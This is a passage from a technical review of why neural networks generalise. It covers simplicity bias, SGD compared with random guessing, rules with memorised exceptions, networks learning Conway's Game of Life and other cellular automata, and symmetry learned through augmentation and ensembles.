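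These arguments apply directly only to random parameter settings that fit the data, not to trained networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD chooses almost uniformly among the settings that fit. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cites later evidence for a version of this assumption, that SGD finds each function that fits the data roughly as often as random sampling would.

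Not all networks are biased towards simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. Almost all the ReLU networks computed smooth, slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or weight size. In tanh and sine networks, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity, and width had no effect.

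The team also built a network whose parameters directly set the strengths of sine waves of every frequency. With random parameters, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the team found the network "practically useless" because it had no bias towards simple functions. Gradient descent alone therefore does not make every architecture generalise.

### Learning by guessing

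Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks without gradient descent. They drew random parameters until a network classified every training example correctly. With very few training examples, this guess-and-check method reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They tested it only on small samples because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. If each guess labelled the examples by coin flip, fitting 16 yes-or-no labels would take about 65,000 guesses and fitting 32 would take over four billion.

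Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in Chiang and colleagues' comparison of SGD with guessing, which used larger starting weights than practitioners normally do. They used each method to produce 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified 16 handwritten digits, all zeros or sevens. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn evenly between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guessing. With the smaller, standard weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while guessing did no better.

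The large starting weights had handicapped SGD by producing large outputs, which made the loss tiny as soon as every example was classified correctly. The gradients then almost vanished, and training stalled with small margins. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying all of a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class.

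Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks they had found by guessing. These networks already fitted every training example, yet further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. On this task, then, the architecture raises the test accuracy of a randomly chosen fit from chance, 50 per cent, to about 83 per cent, and SGD adds about 13 points more.

Making the networks wider improved the results of SGD but left those of guessing almost unchanged, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Adding layers made guessing worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. The researchers do not conclude that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had no more than about 32 images and deep networks can do well with more data. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and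 colleagues, 2025), it is an open question whether guessing would generalise in wide and deep networks.

### Spare units and volume

Simple functions are common among random networks partly because they don't need every hidden unit, so many parameter settings produce the same function. A network with twelve inputs, 100 ReLU units and one output has 1,401 parameters. If a function needs only r of the units, the others can have an outgoing weight of zero, which leaves each one's twelve incoming weights and bias free to take any values. Each unit in use can also be rescaled without changing the function, which gives it one degree of freedom.

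By this count, 1,300 − 12r of the 1,401 directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged. That is 1,276 directions for the XOR of two cells, which needs two units, and 220 for a function that needs ninety. The parameters must take particular values along the remaining 125 or 1,181 directions, so the chance that random parameters land within a small distance δ of a suitable setting shrinks roughly as δ^125 for the first function and δ^1181 for the second.

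Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, use this idea to suggest why networks might ignore noise in their training data. Fitting the noise usually takes many more units than representing a simple rule, so the solutions that follow the rule should take up more volume. They offer this as a possible explanation, not a theorem. They do prove that, for networks with one input and one output, the chance of starting close to a perfect solution grows with width once the network is wide enough.

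Sareen and colleagues also saw this spare capacity when they trained a network with ten hidden units to reproduce the function of a two-unit network. Eight of the ten units formed two groups. The units in each group were copies of one original unit, and their outgoing weights added up to that unit's outgoing weight. The last two units cancelled each other out.

Peleg and Hein, by contrast, found that wider networks were no more likely to fit the data by chance. The two results may be compatible, because classifying 16 images correctly is much easier than coming within a small distance of a perfect solution.

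A preference for large volumes can also favour functions that are too simple to be useful. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, analyse gradient descent with added random noise, which makes the weights move randomly and spend more time in larger regions. They find a preference for low-rank functions in linear networks, and for inactive units in networks with activations such as ReLU. In some cases, this leads to what they call "heat death", in which almost all the probability goes to networks whose output vanishes whatever the input.

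*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* argues that simple functions take up more volume, and that they generalise when the true rule is simple in the same sense. It objects to the popular claim that solutions which generalise well take up more volume, because whether a solution generalises depends on the true rule as well as the training data.

### Simple for a network and simple for a person

Teney and colleagues measured simplicity by frequency, polynomial degree and compressibility. A function has low degree if it can be written without multiplying many inputs together, and it is compressible if a short description can reproduce its list of outputs. The three measures agreed closely on the random networks in the study, but they can disagree on a rule that a person finds simple.

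Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even, is the standard example of a function that is simple by description length but as complicated as possible by degree or frequency. Its description is short because we can generate its list of outputs by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy of the list with every digit flipped, which gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001. If we write the inputs as +1 and −1, parity is the product of all of them, so it has the highest possible degree, and changing any one input reverses the answer.

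ReLU networks generalise poorly on rules whose labels alternate quickly as the input changes. Teney and colleagues trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, with a label that depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the faster the label alternates as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three after the researchers adjusted the scale of the units' inputs. The bias of ReLU networks is therefore closer to a preference for smooth functions than for legible rules. Even so, some networks learn modular arithmetic long after fitting their training data, a delay known as grokking.

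The rule for the strip of cells is easier in this respect, because each output is the XOR of only two cells and so has degree two. But the shortcut that uses cell 9 in place of cell 3 also has degree two. In a fully connected network with random weights, the connections from every cell have the same distribution, so swapping the connections of cells 3 and 9 gives an equally likely network. The true rule for cell 4 and the shortcut therefore take up exactly the same volume, and a preference for large volumes does not favour either one.

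A network may learn a shortcut instead of the rule if the shortcut is simpler. In another of Teney and colleagues' experiments, both a handwritten digit and a coloured band beside it indicated the right answer. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate preference were best at using the digit, and those that favoured very complicated functions were worse at it.

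More data can sometimes overcome a simple shortcut's advantage over the true rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimise the length of the rule plus the length of a message correcting its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 95 per cent of the time, while the true rule takes 100 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter total after about 315 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the paper found that networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

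By the same calculation, training on more doubled strips will not help, because the shortcut never needs a correction on them and so its penalty does not increase.

### The appeal to Occam's razor

Many researchers describe the preference for simple functions as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this name obscures a gap in the justification. In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of the whole set of functions the learner can choose from. A theorem links a simple set to good generalisation, and it applies even when a small set contains only complicated functions. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the one function the network learns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that.

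The simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. For instance, the sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but varying α is enough to separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Parity has a short formula if XOR is a basic operation, and a much longer one if we must write it as a list of cases. The choice of language is therefore an assumption about which rules are likely.

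The earlier calculation with 0.9^m/p is a theorem about networks with random weights, but it does not close this gap. It gives a useful guarantee only if p, the fraction of parameter settings that compute the true rule, is not too small. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a similar objection to existing compression-based bounds, which are tight only when compressible functions happen to fit the data.

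They consider three ways to justify the assumption. The world might be simple in general, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. The way people collect and organise data might produce simple patterns. Or the assumption might hold only in particular fields, for reasons researchers would have to find in each one. The evidence from Teney and colleagues fits this last view best, since the preference of ReLU networks suits many image tasks but hinders them on remainders.

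### Rules with exceptions

Many real tasks need both a rule and a list of exceptions. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of this problem. Each training input is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve. Its label is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers (the teacher's rule) with probability 1 − ε, and a coin flip (a fact to memorise) with probability ε. The learner is not told which labels are facts.

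In the model, the generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule, and the memorisation error is the share of the training facts that it gets wrong. A learner that knew only the rule would have a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of 50 per cent, because the facts are coin flips. A lookup table that guessed on new inputs would have a generalisation error of 50 per cent and a memorisation error of zero. In the cases Farné and colleagues plot, a linear model cannot make both errors reasonably low, whatever the strength of the penalty on its weights.

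Kernel regression can do much better. It gives each training example i a coefficient cᵢ. To make a prediction for an input, it multiplies each cᵢ by the input's similarity to example i, as measured by a function called the kernel, and adds up the results. Many kernels correspond to a network with an infinitely wide layer of fixed random units and a trained output layer.

When d is large, two random inputs are almost at right angles, and only two properties of the kernel matter. One is the strength of its linear part, μ₁², through which examples affect predictions for other inputs. The other, μ⋆², is an extra similarity that each input has only to itself. With squared error and a penalty of strength λ, training solves the following equation for every example:

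label = linear prediction + (μ⋆² + λ)cᵢ

For a new input, the model outputs only the linear prediction. For a training example, it adds a correction, μ⋆²cᵢ, which can store a fact with almost no effect on other inputs, like the spikes in benign overfitting. If λ is zero, the output equals the label for every training example, so the model recalls every fact. The linear prediction can still be good because μ⋆² affects it in the same way as λ, acting as a built-in penalty.

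Farné and colleagues' formulas imply that the best total penalty depends on the share of facts, ε, but not on the amount of data. Generalisation is best when (μ⋆² + λ)/μ₁² equals π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1, which is 0.94 if 10 per cent of the labels are facts. For the ReLU kernel, μ⋆²/μ₁² is only 0.36, so the best generalisation requires a positive λ, and the model then fails to recall some facts. With a kernel whose ratio is exactly 0.94, the model generalises best when λ is zero and recalls every fact. If the ratio is higher, the model still recalls the facts but learns the rule less well.

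With about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, the lowest generalisation error for squared loss is 20.84 per cent, compared with 20.08 per cent for the best possible method, which uses knowledge of how the data were generated. The relative gap widens with more data, because a hundredfold increase eventually cuts the error of kernel regression to a tenth and the best possible error to a hundredth. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its features could match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

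They did test learned features on CIFAR-10. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 car photographs among the 6,144 training images. After training convolutional networks without weight decay, they froze every layer except the output layer, which they refitted with penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the output layer that did best on new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. Training a two-layer network improved both results but did not remove the trade-off. With a four-layer network, the output layer that did best on new images still reproduced every car label.

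Feature learning can therefore improve the rule while still storing the facts, although the experiment does not show how, or whether depth is the reason. The experiment's task is also easier than the mathematical model's because cars look different from cats and dogs, so a network can use the image to detect when the rule does not apply. In the mathematical model, the facts look like any other input. The four-layer network also stores more than a thousand arbitrary answers, so its mechanism includes more than what it uses to distinguish cats from dogs.

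## Can a network learn a simple local rule exactly?

Cellular automata suit this question because researchers know the true rule and can check every cell a network predicts. Most of the experiments use Conway's Game of Life, or Life for short, which runs on a square grid of live and dead cells. Each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

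### A network built by hand

A cell and its eight neighbours can be alive or dead in 2⁹ = 512 ways. A learner that knew only that the rule was local would have to learn 512 separate answers, of which 140 are "alive". But the rule depends only on the cell's own state and how many of its neighbours are alive, not on which ones. That leaves 18 combinations, and in three of them the cell is alive at the next step.

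In Conway's Game of Life, a single number determines whether a cell will be alive at the next step. Let u be the number of live neighbours, plus a half if the cell itself is alive. The cell will be alive exactly when u is 2.5, 3 or 3.5, which correspond to a live cell with two live neighbours, a dead cell with three and a live cell with three. A dead cell with two live neighbours has u = 2 and one with four has u = 4, so both fall outside this range.

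A convolutional network can detect the range with two 3×3 filters, one computing ReLU(u − 3) and the other ReLU(3 − u). Their sum is the distance between u and 3, which is at most 0.5 if the cell is alive at the next step and at least 1 if it is dead. An output unit that switches at 0.75 therefore classifies every cell correctly. Each filter has nine weights and a constant, and the output unit has two weights and a constant, so the network has 23 parameters. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that convolutional networks can represent any cellular automaton, so the open question is whether training finds the right weights.

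### Lucky starts

The smallest networks usually don't learn a simple local rule exactly. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, used a ReLU network much like the one above, with an extra output layer that brings it to 25 parameters. They first set the weights by hand so that the network computes Life perfectly. Then they trained 64 copies from random starting weights, using Adam and a million random grids for each copy. Only three (4.7 per cent) learned the rule.

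Wider networks did better. With three times as many units in each hidden layer, for a total of 85 parameters, more than half of the copies succeeded. Predicting several steps ahead was much harder, even with an extra set of layers for each step. No minimal network learned to predict two or more steps ahead. For three or more steps, even networks 24 times the minimal width succeeded less than half the time.

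Springer and Kenyon relate these results to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large network trains well because it happens to contain a small subnetwork, called a winning ticket, with suitable starting weights. That subnetwork could match the full network's performance if trained alone from those weights. One reason to take the idea seriously is that researchers can often remove 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of performance.

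A rough calculation shows how width could help. The tripled network has six filters and three units that combine them, so it contains 45 copies of the minimal network, one for each choice of two filters and one combining unit. If each copy had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, 88 per cent of the wider networks would contain at least one copy that succeeded. With three separate copies, the figure would be only 13 per cent. The true chance is harder to calculate because the 45 copies share weights and train together.

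Springer and Kenyon tested how much the starting weights matter by taking weights from which a network had learned Life, reversing the sign of one at random and training again. About 20 per cent of these attempts failed, far fewer than from fresh random weights. The failure rate passed 50 per cent after four to six reversals. When they reversed a sign in a network that had already learned Life, about 90 per cent of the networks failed to relearn it. These results fit the hypothesis, but the experiments did not isolate a winning subnetwork inside any of the wider networks.

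Success also depended on the density of live cells in the training grids. The minimal network did best at a density of 0.35, where 14 per cent of copies succeeded, about twice the rate at 0.4 and three times the rate at 0.3. Springer and Kenyon suggest that the best density is the one that produces the most live cells at the next step, because training then includes many births and survivals. If each cell is alive with probability d, the chance that a cell is alive one step later is 28d³(1 − d)⁵(3 − d). This is about 37 per cent when d is 0.38 but only 0.04 per cent when d is 0.9, so a network that always predicts death is almost perfect on crowded grids.

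### A better-shaped unit

Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, dispute the need for extra width. They kept the minimal architecture and changed the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies.

| Activation function | Trainable parameters | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Sigmoid (a smooth step from 0 to 1) | 25 | 0 of 16 |
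| Leaky ReLU (small fixed slope for negative inputs) | 25 | 4 of 16 |
| Square, x² | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| SiLU (a smooth curve similar to ReLU) | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs | 23 | 128 of 128 |
| Quadratic with learned coefficients | 29 | 128 of 128 |

In the last two rows, the weights that combine the filters stayed at their random starting values, and training adjusted only the 3×3 filters and the activation functions.

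Ahmed and Davis had expected ReLU to fit the task poorly. As the number of live neighbours rises, the answer in Life changes from dead to alive and back to dead, but the output of a ReLU never falls as its input rises. A squared unit can compute (u − 3)², which falls and then rises as u increases. Its value is at most 0.25 for cells that live and at least 1 for cells that die, so one squared unit can replace two ReLU units. The shape of the curve can't be the whole explanation, because the ReLU with a learned slope succeeded in every run but only sometimes learned a curve that falls and then rises. Ahmed and Davis leave the question open.

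Even a network with suitable units needs informative training data to learn the rule. The quadratic networks learned Life in all 16 runs for most training densities, but they failed in every run at a density of 0.95, where most training batches had no live cells after one step.

### Do the eight neighbours get equal weights?

Short convolutional filters give a network locality and shift symmetry, but they do not make it treat a cell's eight neighbours alike, because the nine weights in a filter can all differ. Even a network that gives the right answer for all 512 neighbourhoods can have slightly uneven weights. In the hand-built network, for example, we can count one neighbour as 1.2 instead of 1 in both filters without changing any answer.

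*Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life* (2020), a blog post, gives the weights of a trained network with 23 parameters and sigmoid units. In one filter, all eight outer weights lie between 4.2058 and 4.2075. In the other, they lie between −3.6498 and −3.6481. The network could give correct answers with less closely matched weights, so training made it more symmetric than the task requires. The data probably helped, since the training set contained each of the 512 neighbourhoods once, and swapping any two neighbours leaves that set unchanged. This is only one network, so it doesn't show how often training produces such symmetry.

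This network is small enough to interpret by reading its weights. The unit with positive weights switches on when at least four neighbours are alive. The unit with negative weights switches on when the whole 3×3 square contains at most two live cells. The output is "alive" when both units are off, which means that the square has at least three live cells and at most three of them are neighbours. This is equivalent to the rule of Life. Interpreting larger networks requires the extraction methods described in a later section.

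The same post reports that networks trained with Adam also learned nearly equal outer weights within 100 passes through the data, but then often got stuck for thousands more. They usually failed to make the two filters different. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent converged reliably within 200 passes. A network can therefore learn a symmetry of the rule without learning the rule itself, and changing the optimiser can enable a minimal network to learn the rule without added width.

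### One rule for every cell

The benefit of weight sharing, which means applying the same weights at every cell, is clearest when researchers remove it. Wulff and Hertz (1992), in *Learning Cellular Automaton Dynamics with Neural Networks*, trained some networks with shared weights and others with separate weights for each cell, using recorded histories of automata. The networks had no hidden layers, and each unit took a weighted sum of the cells in its neighbourhood and of products of those cells. Products of pairs are enough for Life because (u − 3)² expands into them, so these units had the shape that Ahmed and Davis later found helpful.

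With shared weights, the network learned the exact rule of Life from 200 steps on a 60×60 grid. With separate weights for each cell, it could not even continue the history it was trained on, although some of these histories lasted several hundred steps. On this grid, 200 steps provide 720,000 examples for training the shared weights but only 200 for training each cell's separate weights, fewer than the 512 possible neighbourhoods.

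Wulff and Hertz also trained on nine chaotic one-dimensional automata, whose cells depend on themselves and their two neighbours. They distinguished three levels of success:

- continuing the training history;
- predicting histories from other starting patterns, once the automaton has settled into its typical behaviour;
- giving the right answer for every possible neighbourhood, which means learning the rule.

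With shared weights, the networks reached the middle level for all nine automata after at most ten steps of history. Even after a thousand steps, they learned the full rule for only four, including Rule 90, the rule of the strip of cells. Without shared weights, they could continue all nine histories, but they reached the middle level for only one automaton and never learned a full rule.

The five failures with shared weights resemble the problem of the doubled strips. Under Rule 126, for instance, a cell turns off if it and its two neighbours are all the same, and otherwise turns on. After the first step, an on cell can never have two off neighbours. Both neighbours are off only if the five cells centred on the middle one were all equal in the previous step, and then the middle cell is off too. The history therefore never includes an isolated on cell. Rule 122 differs from Rule 126 only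 in that case, so it fits the history perfectly.

### A transformer finds the neighbourhood

A transformer has to learn locality because it has no built-in 3×3 filter. Its attention layers give each cell a weighted average of information from the whole grid, with weights that depend on the cells' positions and contents. The next section discusses this problem more generally.

In *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life* (2025), the developer montebicyclelo described a small transformer that learned to run the game from random examples. Its attention came to average over the 3×3 square around each cell, which supplies the neighbour count. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, could recover both the neighbour count and the cell's previous state. A final layer then computed whether the cell would live. The network ran 10,000 random grids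 for 100 steps each without an error.

Readers of the report objected that perfect test results and a picture of the attention weights do not prove that the network computes Life exactly. montebicyclelo replied with a partial check. A network trained with a fixed 3×3 average in place of the learned attention was right for all 512 neighbourhoods, and therefore on every grid. With learned attention, distant cells can slightly alter the average, so a complete check at 16×16 would have to cover all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) grids. The learned mechanism closely approximates a local rule, but nobody has checked that it is exact.

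Training was also very sensitive to the random initialisation. The network learned a separate position code for each cell, so it can't easily run on a larger grid, whereas a convolutional network that has learned Life can run on a grid of any size.

### Nearly every cell right

Scoring cells individually can make a network look much better than it is. Guo and Liu (2026) scored whole rollouts instead in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* The network was given eight frames of an 8×8 grid with opposite edges joined and predicted the next eight. A rollout counted as correct only if all 8 × 64 = 512 predicted cells were right.

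Suppose a network predicts each cell correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all 512 predictions in a rollout are correct is then 0.999⁵¹², or about 60 per cent. To get 99 per cent of rollouts entirely right, the network would need to predict each cell with about 99.998 per cent accuracy.

A network's errors are not independent, because one wrong cell can cause others and some rules are harder than others. A standard convolutional network predicted 96.3 per cent of cells correctly one step ahead and 18.9 per cent of rollouts perfectly. If its errors had been independent, only a few rollouts in a billion would have been perfect. The per-cell score therefore does not determine the rollout score, and researchers have to measure both.

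Guo and Liu used the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and its number of live neighbours. They trained on half of the rules and tested at four levels of difficulty. Level 1 uses only Life. Level 2 uses new grids that follow rules from the training half, and level 3 uses rules from the other half, which the network must infer from the eight observed frames. Levels 2 and 3 include only test grids whose observed frames show every case needed for the prediction.

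Level 4 leaves out a case that the network needs, but the network can still infer it. In this set of rules, a live cell and a dead cell with the same number of live neighbours have opposite outcomes when that number is three or four. If the observed frames show what happens to the dead cell, a network that has learned this regularity from other rules can work out what happens to the live one.

| Network | Parameters | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
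|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 116,097 | 100% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 165,825 | 100% | 25.8% | 5.3% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 924,801 | 100% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 2,866,753 | 100% | 37.3% | 43.1% |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 6,581,505 | 100% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion | 85,697 | 24.9% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are the average share of perfect rollouts over three training runs. Results at levels 2 and 3 were similar, so the transformers that did well were inferring rules from the frames rather than recalling them from training.

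Guo and Liu had predicted that accuracy would rise steadily with the transformer's size, but the four-layer network did best. At both six and eight layers, one run in three never learned to use the observed frames and completed only 4.1 per cent of rollouts. The other runs at those sizes completed 49 to 85 per cent, but none was exact. Training budgets were equal, and the six-layer network that completed 49 per cent reached 88 per cent in a separate run with five times as many steps. More steps did not help any of the networks that had failed to learn to use the observed frames.

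They also retrained the architecture of LifeGPT, a transformer developed for the Game of Life (Berkovich and Buehler, 2024). On unseen rules, each of its three runs got at least 99.8 per cent of cells right, but the runs completed 95, 51 and 47 per cent of rollouts.

### Three repairs

Guo and Liu traced the failures to three missing connections in the flow of information, and found a small change to supply each one.

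Transformers can fail to identify which cells are neighbours because they read each frame as a list of 64 cells. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which gives the attention layers the distance between two items in the list. A cell's left-hand neighbour in the previous frame is usually 65 places back, but for a cell in the first column it is at the other end of the row, 57 places back. A two-layer transformer with this encoding completed only 39.1 per cent of rollouts of Life, and 95 per cent of its errors were on the border. Encoding rows and columns separately raised the completion rate to 100 per cent without adding parameters.

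The transformers in the table avoided this problem by learning a code for each position. On unseen rules, encoding rows and columns separately raised a four-layer rotary network's score from 82.6 to 99.3 per cent but did not help a two-layer network, so being able to identify neighbours is not enough.

To infer an unseen rule, a network must find an earlier cell with the same state and neighbour count, then look up that cell's state in the next frame. The standard networks receive both pieces of information but rarely learn to connect them. Guo and Liu built this connection into the two-layer transformer by attaching to each cell its 3×3 neighbourhood from the previous frame. This added 704 parameters and raised the transformer's score on unseen rules from 25.8 to 99.9 per cent. In a redesigned convolutional network with less than a sixth of the original's parameters, a filter spanning two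 frames raised the score from 18.9 to 99.7 per cent.

A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Guo and Liu compared versions of one network that had the same number of parameters and the same starting weights and differed only in which frames their memory could combine. Every version that combined two neighbouring frames completed at least 99.8 per cent of rollouts. Versions that stored single frames completed 87.9 per cent with learned positions and 15.6 per cent without them.

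Diffusion models, the third type, start from random noise and remove it in stages. The standard model refines all eight future frames together, so it calculates later frames from earlier ones that are still changing. Guo and Liu trained a deeper diffusion model on Life. With the same weights, it completed 42.2 per cent of rollouts when it refined all frames together and 99.9 per cent when it finished each frame before starting the next. The order matters in Life because the model has to work out each step before the next. It made little difference for simulated billiard balls moving at constant speed, because a ball's later position follows directly from its present position and velocity.

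The smallest networks that completed every test rollout on unseen rules had 2,625 and 3,798 parameters. Both are simple transformers that store each observed case together with its outcome. Much of their success is due to their designers, who supplied the 3×3 neighbourhood, an internal code with 18 places for the 18 possible cases, and the pairing of each case with its outcome. The networks still had to learn to recognise the cases. The 2,625-parameter network was less reliable on unfiltered training data, scoring 84, 100 and 93 per cent in its three runs. About a third of the grids in that data needed a case that the observed frames did not show.

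At level 4, these two networks reached only 42.2 and 71.5 per cent, because looking up a matching case doesn't help when the frames contain no match. Versions that read from memory four times reached 99.5 per cent, although the smaller one also needed a loss that gave extra weight to the rare cells with missing evidence. Guo and Liu had to make grids with such cells 10 per cent of the training data, because they occur naturally only about twice in 10,000.

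### More capacity or more structure

Extra capacity helped Springer and Kenyon's networks because the architecture already combined the right nine cells. The remaining problem was poor initial weights, and adding units made a good initialisation more likely. Even so, a better activation function improved results more, with fewer parameters.

In Guo and Liu's experiments, going from two to four layers more than tripled the transformer's score on unseen rules. Attaching the previous neighbourhood improved the two-layer network even more, while adding less than a thousandth as many parameters. Longer training did not make up for the missing connection in the convolutional network, since five times as many steps raised its score only from 18.9 to about 20.6 per cent.

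Structure helps only if it matches the rule, and a rule can be local, symmetric and easy to state but still hard for a network to learn. *Probing the Inductive Bias of Neural Networks through Learning Random Cellular Automata* (2026) tested typical architectures on artificial worlds, switching properties such as local interaction and chaotic behaviour on and off. Such physical properties made the patterns easier to learn, and some were essential, but they did not guarantee success. The number of parts a network had to consider together predicted with surprising accuracy whether it would learn the pattern. Parity is the extreme case, because it depends on every input at once.

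## Do networks find symmetry and locality that nobody built in?

Ordinary networks can learn a symmetry when the training data show it in full, but they usually fail to extend it to cases missing from the data. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, for example, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers, using the sixteen even numbers for training and the sixteen odd ones for testing. A fully connected network copied every training number but only 12 per cent of the test numbers. A convolutional network, with its shared weights, copied all the test numbers.

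The fully connected network fails because the even numbers in the training set all end in 0 in binary, so gradient descent never moves the weights from the last digit away from their random starting values. Copying is shift-symmetric, but neither the data nor the architecture indicates that the last digit works like the others. Data augmentation is one remedy that leaves the architecture unchanged, and here it would mean adding shifted copies of the training numbers, so that 00010 also supplies 00001.

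### Symmetric on average

A single network may still treat equivalent inputs differently when the augmentation is complete, meaning that transforming any training example gives another training example. For example, a linear model with two weights might be trained on the single example x = (1, 1), y = 2, which stays the same when the two inputs are swapped. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so a model that starts with weights (c, d) ends with (1 + δ, 1 − δ), where δ = (c − d)/2. It then predicts 5 + δ for the input (3, 2) and 5 − δ for (2, 3).

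A model that starts at (d, c) ends with the opposite δ. If both starts are equally likely, the average prediction is 5 for both inputs, so the average is symmetric even though almost no individual model is.

The same argument works for deep networks. Rotating or reordering the inputs of a fully connected network has the same effect as making the reverse change to its first-layer weights. Every network therefore has a twin whose output on the original input matches the first network's output on the transformed input. If the starting weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, both twins are equally likely. If the data are closed under the transformation, the twins have the same loss and remain twins at every step of gradient descent. Averaging over all starting weights then gives a symmetric function, even before training and on inputs unlike the training data.

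*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that ensembles of infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime learn equivariance through data augmentation. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the need for infinite width and extends the result to stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation. Its theorem requires that the distribution of starting weights be symmetric and that the transformation turn every network the architecture allows into another that it allows. A convolutional filter whose outline changes under a quarter turn breaks the second condition for rotations.

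Gerken and Kessel tested the result on a physics model, a 5×5 grid of spins whose energy stays the same when the grid turns by 90 degrees. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of single networks varied across the four rotations by about 82 per cent of a typical energy. The average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by 0.8 per cent. In another test, they trained networks on images of clothing at sixteen angles and showed them handwritten digits. On average, single networks gave the same answer for a rotated digit as for the unrotated one at 12.8 of the sixteen angles, and ensembles of 100 networks did so at 15.2.

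The average of many fully connected networks also has symmetries that the data have by accident. In the doubled strips, swapping cells 3 and 9 leaves the data unchanged, so by the twin argument the average must treat the two cells identically. The ensemble will therefore get some strips wrong, however many networks it contains.

Symmetric data can also prevent a learner from finding the rest of a symmetry. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied a kernel method that repeatedly adjusts its features. They trained it to add numbers modulo 61 on every pair except those of the form (a, a). This training set contains the mirror image (b, a) of every pair (a, b), and test accuracy was 0 per cent. Removing one random pair, which left its mirror image without a partner, raised accuracy to 98 per cent with one type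 of kernel. Another type needed about 200 removals to reach 91 per cent. Removing pairs together with their mirror images never helped.

Swapping the two numbers in (3, 3) gives the same pair, so a learner that has learned only the swap cannot connect this pair to any training example. It would also need the symmetry that turns (3, 3) into (4, 2). In a related experiment, Tomàs and colleagues started the method with features that encoded only part of the symmetry, and it generalised only to the points that part could reach.

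### Which symmetries a transformer learns easily

In practice, data augmentation is incomplete, because nobody can add every rotation of every object. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes, each given as a set of points. The training data included a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. The transformer learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size from few copies, but needed more to learn to ignore combinations of these. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction, were hardest, and accuracy on them stayed lower even with many copies.

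The transformer's attention layers help explain this order. The attention score between two points x and y is xᵀBy, where B is a matrix of learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product, which rotations and reflections don't change. Learning such a B is therefore enough to make the network insensitive to all rotations at once, including those missing from its training data. Stretching changes dot products, so the network can't learn to ignore it in the same way. In a transformer trained on sixteen rotated copies of each shape, the attention patterns for new shapes barely changed when the shapes were rotated.

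The learned symmetries also held for larger transformations than any in training. On rotations and reflections, the transformer was only slightly less accurate than PointNet, a network with a dedicated module for realigning its input. A simpler network that processes each point separately before combining the results did little better than guessing on large shifts. An architecture can therefore make one symmetry much easier to learn than another, even when neither is built in.

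### Extending a symmetry to a new class

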